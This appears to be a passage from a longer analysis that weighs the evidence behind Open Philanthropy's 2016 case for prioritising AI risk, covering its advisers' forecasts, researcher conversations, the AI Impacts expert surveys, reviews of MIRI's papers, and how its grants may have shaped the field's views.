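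Whether transformative AI arrives by 2036 will be only a limited test of the estimate. Its arrival would be ten times as likely under a 10% estimate as under a 1% estimate. If it doesn't arrive, that would barely count against the 10% estimate, which gave that outcome a 90% chance, compared with 99% under the other. The advisers' detailed claims about deep learning were a more demanding test, and those claims have mostly held up.

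The success of this forecast should make people trust the advisers more about AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence for the argument about accidents. Anyone who expected powerful AI soon and expected it to be safe would have made the same forecast. Fast progress does make the question of safety more urgent.

The advisers' record on AI progress might still be some evidence that they judge accidents well, since people who are right about one hard question may be right about another. Suppose there was a 50% chance in 2016 that the advisers were good judges of progress, and their record has raised it to 80%. Suppose also that good judges of progress have a 50% chance of being good judges of accidents, and others a 40% chance. The chance that the advisers judge accidents well then rises only from 45% to 48%. A reader who sees a closer link between knowing how networks learn and knowing whether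 people could control a very capable one should raise the estimate by more.

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 with Olah and others. He is its chief executive, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Because their company depends on building powerful AI, their continued agreement about how soon it will arrive and how dangerous it may be adds little to what they thought in 2016. Anthropic did not exist then, so it can't have biased the original estimate, though Amodei was already working for companies that hoped to build such systems. Some critics see their work at Anthropic as a sign that neither man took the accident argument very seriously, while supporters see it as what people would do if they thought the technology was coming anyway and wanted careful developers in front. Their work there fits either explanation, so it is poor evidence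 about the argument itself.

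## Conversations and surveys with machine-learning researchers

Karnofsky wanted to hear from more researchers than the six who had worked on the list of core problems. In the couple of months before May 2016, his staff approached 35 AI and machine learning researchers with whom they had no strong relationship, described Open Philanthropy's plans and views, and asked for comments. That May, Katja Grace and four colleagues began a survey of more than 1,600 machine learning authors, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The researchers in these two groups were less influenced by MIRI and FHI than anyone else whose opinion bears on the 2016 case.

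### The 25 conversations

By 6 May, 25 of the 35 researchers had talked to the staff. Open Philanthropy said that about three-quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were students or junior researchers at leading departments and laboratories. The staff made a particular effort to find sceptics and likely critics. Because the conversations were confidential and often brief, Karnofsky did not say who held which view.

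He had expected many researchers to dismiss the risks, but fewer did. A couple were highly sceptical. Most did not seem to have spent much time on the question, and those who had opinions generally seemed to support his views and goals, though he warned that they would not endorse everything in his posts. The conversations made the staff slightly more positive about the cause and their plans for it.

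A few well-known researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, which makes the result hard to interpret. If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics made up 2 of 25, or 8%. If three of the ten missing researchers were also strong sceptics, the share rises to 5 of 35, or 14%. If all ten were, it rises to 12 of 35, or 34%, but that is an upper limit, since some may have been too busy or may not yet have set a date. The 8% figure is surprisingly low, given that the staff had sought out sceptics. There may have been few to find, the staff may not have known where to look, or strong sceptics may have been less willing to talk to a foundation about AI risk.

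The 25 researchers were not close to Open Philanthropy, and most had given the argument too little thought to have copied it from Bostrom or MIRI. But the staff explained their own views before asking for a reaction, so the researchers did not form their opinions independently. The staff also planned to fund research in the field, and although confidentiality protected critics from their colleagues, the funder still knew who said what. A researcher who thought the danger imaginary could also welcome grants for more reliable machine learning, and had little reason to start an argument about superintelligence in a short conversation.

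Suppose a researcher who has hardly considered the subject responds warmly 80% of the time if the funder's case is sound, and 70% of the time if it is not. One warm response then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, and five independent ones would roughly double the odds that the case is sound. A warm response from someone who had studied the argument and looked for its faults would be much stronger evidence, but the staff apparently met few such people, so a slight change of mind was about right.

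Open Philanthropy needed able researchers to accept its money and work on these problems, and the conversations were better evidence of whether they would than of whether its argument was right. A hostile reception would have been a serious warning. The staff would have learned more about the argument by asking the researchers what they thought before telling them Open Philanthropy's view.

### Asking everyone who had published

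The survey opened on 3 May, three days before Karnofsky's announcement, which was too late to influence it. Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They tried to contact everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015.

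*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were each asked to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median was 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

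Grace has run the survey three more times. She explained its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, and the results of the latest round came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives that round's main figures.

| Year of survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
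| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 17% | 5% ("extremely bad"); 5% or 10% (extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version) |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 of about 20,000 | 15% | 5% ("extremely bad"); 5% or 10% (extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version) |
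| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 of 19,874, of which the team analysed 1,580 | 10% | 10% (extinction or disempowerment, general version) |

The median answer to the general version of the question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so a shift of a few people in every hundred can be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 2024 mean was 18.3% because some respondents gave very high figures, and 26% put the chance at 25% or more. The average that Müller and Bostrom reported is not comparable with these medians because it also counted merely bad outcomes.

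The 2016 survey also provided an outside check on Karnofsky's estimate of 10% by 2036. In aggregate, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and they gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. Even the slower forecast reaches 10% in 2036, and for a more demanding event than the one Karnofsky had in mind, so his estimate was evidently not confined to his friends. The researchers were giving quick answers, but they had not been selected for their interest in the subject.

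### Different words, different numbers

Respondents could take an "extremely bad" outcome to mean something short of extinction, so in 2022 Grace's team added a question about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the general version of this question was 5%, the same as for the old question. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a summary of that round, treats the match as a sign that people answering the old question had not merely been exaggerating lesser disasters.

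Grace was more cautious in 2025, acknowledging that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for people losing power over their future. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and AI researchers she has talked to often seem more worried about things other than extinction. A newspaper that reports the figure as the risk of extinction is therefore probably overstating that risk.

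The new question exists in three versions, and the team assigns each respondent one at random:

- the chance that AI advances will ever cause extinction or disempowerment;
- the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause it;
- the chance that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years.

In 2023 the median answers to the three versions were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the disaster. The versions were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that more worried people happened to get the second. A likelier explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more probable. The third median should be lower than the first unless nearly all the danger falls within a century.

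IFLScience, a science news site, quoted another comparison from the 2023 survey. While 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, between 41% and 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least that chance, depending on how the question was worded. Wording can change the median by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a rough estimate, but it matters far more for dates. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

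Respondents may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller, such as one in a million. Grace doubts that this happens often, because someone with such a figure in mind who felt obliged to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. It would also be strange if people who wrote 5% were confused while the many who wrote 10% or 50% meant what they said. This is a good defense of the median, but the same people might still give a lower figure if first prompted to think about other rare events, as the enormous wording effect in the earlier survey suggests.

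### Who ran the surveys and who paid for them

The 2016 team thanked Nick Bostrom for inspiring the work and FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy for supporting it. In 2013 Grace had written a MIRI technical report on progress in algorithms, and in 2022 the affiliations she could put on her invitations included Oxford, FHI and MIRI. Dafoe later worked at FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) lists the Centre as the affiliation of three of its six authors, including Dafoe. People close to MIRI and FHI therefore designed the main surveys that outsiders cite to show that worry about AI is widespread, and Open Philanthropy, whose case those surveys support, helped to pay for the first.

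Such ties can influence a survey without any dishonesty. People who worry about extinction are more likely to ask about it and to use it as the example of an extremely bad outcome. They also decide what to put in the summary. The 2016 questionnaire showed some respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about advanced AI. However, the team asked the questions in a roughly fixed order, and the one about good and bad outcomes came before the excerpt, though after three questions about an "intelligence explosion".

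The team invited every author it could reach instead of selecting individual respondents. Karnofsky's friends and the institutes' former staff could take part only if they had published at the conferences the survey covered, and each counted as one respondent among hundreds. This removes the bias from friendship that makes the advisers' 10% figure hard for an outsider to use. It also means that Open Philanthropy's grants could affect the results only by changing what the field as a whole believed. The results could still be biased by the choice of questions or by who chose to answer.

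One comparison suggests that the ties did not push the estimates up. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, in which Zhang and Dafoe were also involved. Its respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of only 2%, though Our World in Data (2023) notes that the question was similar but not identical. People linked to FHI would be unlikely to publish such a result if they were steering their surveys towards alarm.

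Grace has also answered the charge that she might want to please her funders. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has no need to earn it with convenient results. Much of it goes to respondents, who get $50 each, to raise the response rate and reduce bias. This is a persuasive answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but the money may have been easy to find because the funders already thought the question important enough to ask four times. The public could then end up with more surveys on extinction than on the dangers that most AI researchers put first, even if nobody adjusted a question.

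Surveys by people outside this circle are less useful than they could be because they seldom ask the same question. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who disagreed with Bostrom, had one question sent to 193 Fellows of the main American association for AI, and 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it, but did not ask about danger. In another survey, which let more than 4,000 AI researchers write in their main worry, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict Grace's results, since a person can think a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

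The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative long-run effect on humanity, and 48.5% expected a fairly or very good one. Expecting an extremely negative effect is a much stronger claim than giving it a 10% chance. The poll is too small to settle anything, but it shows that a news outlet with no connection to the institutes can also find serious concern among researchers.

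### The researchers who did not reply

The response rate has fallen from 21% to 10% in the latest survey. In 2016 the team compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). The team judged the differences small, and neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. The comparison relied on public records, so it could not show whether non-respondents were less worried about AI.

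Grace's checks on the 2023 survey address that more directly:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question went on to reach the end, so few can have walked out when they came to extinction.
- About 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Hardly anyone who works on AI safety would have given a weaker answer, so such people can have made up only about a tenth of the sample.
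- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

The third check is the strongest, because someone who can barely remember thinking about the question is unlikely to have filled in a survey to promote a view on it. Grace also tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of FHI and MIRI, and noticed no systematic effect on the response rate, though she concedes that this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Of the twelve who answered, two objected to what such research might lead to.

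In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 34% of the field, and if they were three times as likely, 26%. The median estimate would drop below 10% in both cases, but a quarter or a third of the field would still hold a view that Karnofsky in 2012 had thought no serious expert would endorse.

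The surveys give some idea of how many strong sceptics Open Philanthropy's staff could have expected to meet. In 2022, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. If a quarter of researchers in 2016 were strong sceptics, a random sample of 25 would include two or fewer only about 3% of the time. If strong sceptics were half as willing as others to talk to a funder, that chance would rise to 29%. The small number of strong sceptics in the 25 conversations is therefore compatible with a quarter of the field holding that view. The comparison is rough, because the survey came six years later and someone who answers 0% may still be polite about the research.

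### Which parts of the argument researchers accept

Bostrom's argument relies on a fast transition, which the 2016 respondents did not expect. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and gave a 60% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of reaching that level. On speed, the researchers were therefore closer to Karnofsky than to Bostrom.

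Support for safety research has grown more clearly than belief in any particular danger. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from about half in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 72% in 2024. This is the part of the 2016 case that the surveys support best, though researchers can call for more research without committing themselves to anything. The 2024 respondents were evenly split on the pace of AI development, with 34% saying a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic and 34% a slower one.

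These opinions deserve more weight when the respondents know the argument well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, concludes that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff had noticed the same thing in their conversations nine years earlier. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had not. Studying the argument may have made them more worried, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

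The respondents' ignorance makes the survey a useful test of whether machine learning researchers shared a decisive objection to the argument, as Karnofsky once supposed they did. If they had, their answers should have clustered near zero. A quarter did answer zero, but about half gave 10% or more. The survey would not reveal an objection that only a few people knew.

The researchers also worried most about different risks than MIRI and Bostrom did. In 2024, 83% said that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and about growing inequality, and 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI system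 with badly chosen goals. Most of the field worries about misuse, which was one of the two main risks in the 2016 case and the one that owed less to MIRI and FHI.

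## Grants and the researchers who received them

Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk in August 2015, nine months before Karnofsky announced that the subject would be a priority. Over the next seven years it funded MIRI, Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, OpenAI and 40 doctoral students. Their agreement with the 2016 case counts for more if they held their views before they received the money, and if they could have changed those views without losing it.

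### The grants outside MIRI

The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million of Musk's gift in its first round. GiveWell worked closely with the institute while it received and judged the proposals, and GiveWell's staff concluded that there were more good ones than the institute could fund. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Dewey helped the institute run the competition, and Open Philanthropy later hired him to run its AI programme. The institute's conference had also helped change Karnofsky's mind, and a 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the Berkeley grant partly to that change.

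Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the Berkeley centre. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted a place where researchers could learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and thought new academic centres were a common part of successful attempts to build a field. They had discussed funding with Russell several times. They considered him more focused on the risks that concerned them than any mainstream academic of similar seniority, so his agreement was one reason for the grant.

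Open Philanthropy also published a forecast, which few funders do. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre's reputation reasonably good. The spending is easy to check, but the judgement of reputation depended on people who had helped to make Open Philanthropy's case for prioritizing AI risk.

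In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended its largest early grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its safety and governance work. Amodei and Christiano were working at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant.

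According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy has generally not published relationship disclosures since August 2017, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that mattered to the basic case for a grant. It made the change to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, which is a fair concern when the relationships are romantic or domestic. But outsiders now have to rely on the funder's judgement of how independent a grantee is.

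### What the reviewers thought of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review before deciding on its first grant to MIRI in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, judged the quality of some of the papers. The four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) also judged whether the work would make AI safer. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff asked for work by newer MIRI researchers, partly to avoid papers Christiano had helped write.

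Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

The paper they liked best was about software that rewrites itself. Such a program might require proof that its new version is safe before installing it, but Gödel's theorems prevent a powerful logical system from proving its own consistency, so the program cannot simply accept a successor that reasons in the same way. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote a tool in which each extra round of approval requires one stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. With enough of these assumptions, a program could approve as many successors as its designers wanted. The outside reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world could have started on such a project right away, though he noted that Fallenstein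 and Kumar had not yet tried the tool on any self-updating software. One adviser found the paper impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because he expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and seldom on proofs.

Another paper dealt with how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. Nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰, but a sensible guesser would give each digit from 0 to 9 a chance of about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because the definition of pi determines the digit, and each possibility therefore has probability 0 or 1. The paper described a method whose estimates become consistent with each other in the long run. One outside reviewer objected that the number of steps it needs grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 when n is 3 and about 18 billion billion when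 n is 6. He also suspected that anyone who stopped the computation early could never tell how good the current estimate was.

The third paper was about learning when the right answers arrive late. If the answer to question n arrives after about eⁿ steps, a learner has seen only six answers after 1,000 steps and cannot tell which adviser to follow. The paper showed that a learner could still succeed if one of its advisers was always the best possible. An outside reviewer found mistakes in the proof, which he thought were fixable with considerable effort. He estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the main ideas. A second reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

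None of the four published adviser reviews rated a paper as more promising than typical safety research. One adviser listed work he thought did more for the problem of reasoning with limited computing power, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers. He called the list very biased. The advisers knew their own kind of research best, which is a reason to give their verdict on MIRI's mathematics less weight than the outsiders'.

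### MIRI's reply

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with much of the criticism. He did not find the papers on probability and late answers particularly compelling on their own. MIRI was interested in the clash between the simplest method for respecting logical relationships between statements and the simplest method for learning patterns from data. Work on combining the two had led to MIRI's fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had asked the funder to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano had seen it.

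He agreed with the advisers that people would probably build the first very capable systems without a deep theory of how those systems reason. His real disagreement with them was over two points that a review of three mathematical papers could not settle. He thought that making such systems safe without the theory would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of system came first.

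Soares had predicted the results before the reviews began. He thought most outside reviewers would be lukewarm and that each of the three papers had at most a 20% chance of an adviser considering it good for reducing AI risk. He was about right except on two details. He had given the paper on self-updating software only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it received the best one. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result about late answers incorrect, and someone did.

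MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not its work was valuable. To the extent that this is true, a poor review is only weak evidence that the work is worthless. If reviewers would be lukewarm 95% of the time about worthless work and 80% of the time about valuable work, a lukewarm review is only about 1.2 times as likely if the work is worthless. For the same reason, it is hard for MIRI to show that the work is valuable. The reviewers' specific objections were more useful than their verdicts, because anyone with the right training can check whether a proof has a mistake.

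### Paying for research the funder doubted

Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might support. It considered all the reviewed output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which was roughly the scenario that had made the cause urgent for Karnofsky.

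So Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, at a time when MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Its staff gave several reasons:

- They might be wrong about the research. Christiano had thought about the subject longest of the four advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
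- MIRI was pessimistic about standard methods, and they wanted some people in the field to look for ways in which those methods could fail.
- MIRI had described the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisers and decision-makers agreed that it should receive some money in recognition of this.
- MIRI seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values", especially on effective altruism.
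- Its staff had spent a great deal of time on the review.

They also faulted MIRI for its undiplomatic way of communicating, which they believed had often made mainstream researchers dismiss the value alignment problem or avoid it for fear of association with MIRI. This seems at odds with their recognition of MIRI's early work, but MIRI may have been both the first to explain the problem well and a reason computer scientists ignored it.

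The decision shows that MIRI could get funding without sharing the funder's view of what research to do. It is weaker evidence that the funder would support people who disagreed with it more deeply, because both thought that AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work on preventing it, and the staff counted shared values in MIRI's favour. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have had no obvious grant to apply for, except perhaps one for work on more reliable machine learning.

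### How the grants grew

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it increased its support after one. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the new grant was $3.75 million over three years and was meant to supply about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. The staff had not previously found anyone with similar standing and interest in AI safety who was as excited. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the staff sceptical.

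One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence that research is valuable if the funder has asked many people. If each of 13 reviewers has a 10% chance of being excited by work that has no value, the chance that at least one will be excited is about 75%. The reviewer also had to be interested in AI safety, which excluded capable people who thought the subject misguided. But logical induction was newer than most of the work that the original 12 had judged, and MIRI thought it more impressive. The staff concluded only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and one well-informed enthusiast matters more for that claim than the average opinion.

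After 2017 the grants to MIRI no longer depended mainly on reviews of its research. A committee for effective altruism support set the amounts by combining its members' judgements. Good Ventures lists a 2019 grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy said its staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, again with no change in its stated view. The four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy never claimed that MIRI's research had proved itself, so the growing sums are not a sign that it had.

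### Forty doctoral students

Open Philanthropy selected more directly for interest in the subject when it awarded fellowships to doctoral students in machine learning. It chose the first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants, looking for academic excellence, careful reasoning, and a desire to focus their research on how AI might affect the world on a large scale and over the long term. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) names eight more fellows, from over 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy chose 10 from more than 380 applicants in 2020 and four from 397 in 2021. The 11 chosen in 2022 brought the total to 40 fellows and about $8.7 million.

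From 2018 to 2021, fewer than 3% of applicants won fellowships. A sceptic who wanted to investigate whether AI will cause a catastrophe could have met the criterion of interest in long-term impacts, but few sceptics want to spend five years on that question. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a funder likewise changes a field by choosing among people who already differ. Some of these fellows will become professors and supervise students.

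### How much of the money came from one funder

Open Philanthropy's share of the money differs a great deal between recipients:

| Recipient and period | Money from the funder | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.19 million | About $6 million planned from Musk's gift | About a sixth of the combined total |
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.5 million | Projected spending of $1.8–2 million | 25–28% |
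| Russell's centre, first year | $1.1 million | Planned spending of $1.5–2 million | 56–74% |
| MIRI, 2020–21 | $4.38 million a year | Predicted budget | About 60% |
| MIRI, early 2026 | $10 million, from Moskovitz | $16.3 million in recent donations | 61% |

The figure for 2020–21 comes from MIRI (2020) and includes part of the 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy had meant to use $1.46 million from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo for the 2020 grant, but it later dropped that partnership and found the money elsewhere. The last row comes from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), in which MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Tallinn, matched $1.6 million of that.

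Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. His charity has received money from Open Philanthropy, so he knows the field well but has little distance from it. The estimate excludes spending by AI companies and governments. If together they spent as much as philanthropists did, Good Ventures' share of the total would be a little over a quarter.

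Philanthropic funding matters more for independent researchers, who have few other sources of money if they lose a grant. One couple's decisions can also cut off funding to part of the field. In June 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas, which together had received less than 5% of its annual giving. Organisations in those areas may have lost a far larger share of their own funding.

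### Three ways to come to agree

A grantee who agrees with the funder may have agreed before the grant, been persuaded by evidence or argument, or adapted to the funder's views. Adapting need not be dishonest, since people read what their colleagues read, and a researcher whose next grant depends on the problem being serious has less reason to look for signs that it isn't.

Dated statements from before a researcher first discussed money with the funder would show that they already agreed with it. If evidence persuaded a researcher, they should be able to name it, and similar researchers who received no money should have changed their views in the same direction. If researchers instead adapted their views to the funder's, the changes would follow grants and renewals more closely than new evidence, would be larger among funded researchers than among others, and might partly reverse when the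 money stopped.

The fellowships offer the best chance of such a comparison. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications between 2018 and 2021, and some of the people it rejected must have been nearly as good as those it accepted. Suppose 60% of fellows and 60% of those who narrowly missed thought a catastrophe at least 10% likely when they applied, and five years later the figures were 80% and 75%. The fellowship would then account for about 5 points of the fellows' 20-point rise. Even those 5 points might reflect persuasion rather than the influence of the money, since fellows have more time to study the arguments. Asking the same people again after the fellowship ended would help separate the two.

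### Three grantees whose earlier views are on record

Russell is the clearest example of prior agreement. In February 2014, two and a half years before his centre received its grant, he talked to GiveWell about the problem of specifying what a machine should value. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246, which brings the total to about $17.5 million. The money can't have caused his view, but it did make that view more prominent. His continued agreement since 2016 adds little to what he had said before. The seven professors who joined him at the centre are harder to judge, because nobody published interviews with them beforehand.

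Christiano agreed with MIRI about the danger but disagreed about the research. He had written papers with its staff, and in 2016 he was the adviser most sympathetic to its work. Yet one anonymous reviewer cited one of his essays as the reason for doubting that self-updating systems posed the special problem MIRI described. He received money through the Future of Life Institute's programme, but his views did not move closer to MIRI's afterwards. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 22%, while MIRI's leaders were describing human extinction as the default result. Because his moderate views were also close to the funder's, his case cannot show whether the funder would have kept supporting someone whose views moved away from its own.

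Dietterich's earlier views were furthest from MIRI's. He told GiveWell in April 2014 that he saw no evidence that a runaway chain of self-improvement was likely, but that he favoured grants for safety research. The institute's programme funded him in 2015. That October he and Horvitz argued in a computing magazine that researchers should investigate loss of control even if they thought the risk was very small and far off. This was almost exactly what he had said before the grant, so he is a good example of a recipient who stayed sceptical, though he was already a senior professor and did not depend on the money.

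MIRI's views diverged from those of its main funder. In 2016 Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, and MIRI became much more pessimistic during the years when Open Philanthropy paid for about half its work. Its reserves may have made this easier. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go several years after 2019 without a formal fundraiser (MIRI 2024). Moskovitz gave his $10 million after MIRI's leaders had published a book arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI.

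These examples make simple adaptation unlikely for well-known people. They are weaker evidence about doctoral students and young researchers on one-year grants, who have more to lose. Adaptation would probably be most common among them, but nobody recorded their earlier views.

### Critics of the funder's influence

Benjamin Hoffman, who blogs about effective altruism and other subjects, criticised the OpenAI grant in *An OpenAI Board Seat Is Surprisingly Expensive* (2017). The $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and Hoffman argued that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat for that money alone. He argued that it must also have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for its concern about safety, and that each organisation then made the other look more credible.

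In another essay that year, *Effective Altruism Is Self-Recommending*, Hoffman complained more broadly that organisations in the movement were gaining trust and money by pointing to the trust and money they already had, before anyone could check their results. This resembles the double counting in Karnofsky's account of his own growing trust in the community, though Hoffman was accusing the organisations of something closer to a confidence trick.

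Open Philanthropy had partly answered the first point in advance. It agreed that the money was not the main benefit and said the case for the grant rested on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky has since defended the board seat as a way to help at a crucial early time. Even if he is right, Hoffman may still be right about the endorsement, because a seat that brings influence also lends the funder's name. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Moskovitz was among its first investors, so he has had a financial interest in one of the companies whose risks his foundation pays people to study.

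*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues, examines the field as a whole through four parts of its activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues found that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had formed a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge support each other. A newcomer might find the subject through career advice, learn its arguments on a forum, win a prize for an essay and then do research that others in the community cite. Members have also taken jobs in technology companies, the media and policy organisations, where they continue to shape the public debate.

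This account of how a view could spread without much outside testing is plausible, and much of it fits Open Philanthropy's own documents, but it comes from an interpretive study with no comparison group. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also recruit students, give each other prizes and cite each other's work, and most of them are right about the main facts. AI safety differs in that so much of its charitable money comes from one source and experiments have so far tested only parts of its central claim. Defenders can fairly add that someone had to pay for the work, and that in 2016 almost nobody else would.

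### Prizes for disagreeing

Open Philanthropy has also paid people who argued against its views. In March 2023 it announced the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would inform its staff's thinking on either how likely AGI was to be developed by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. A panel of its employees judged the entries, and most of the six winners argued that AGI would come later or be less dangerous than many people in the field believed.

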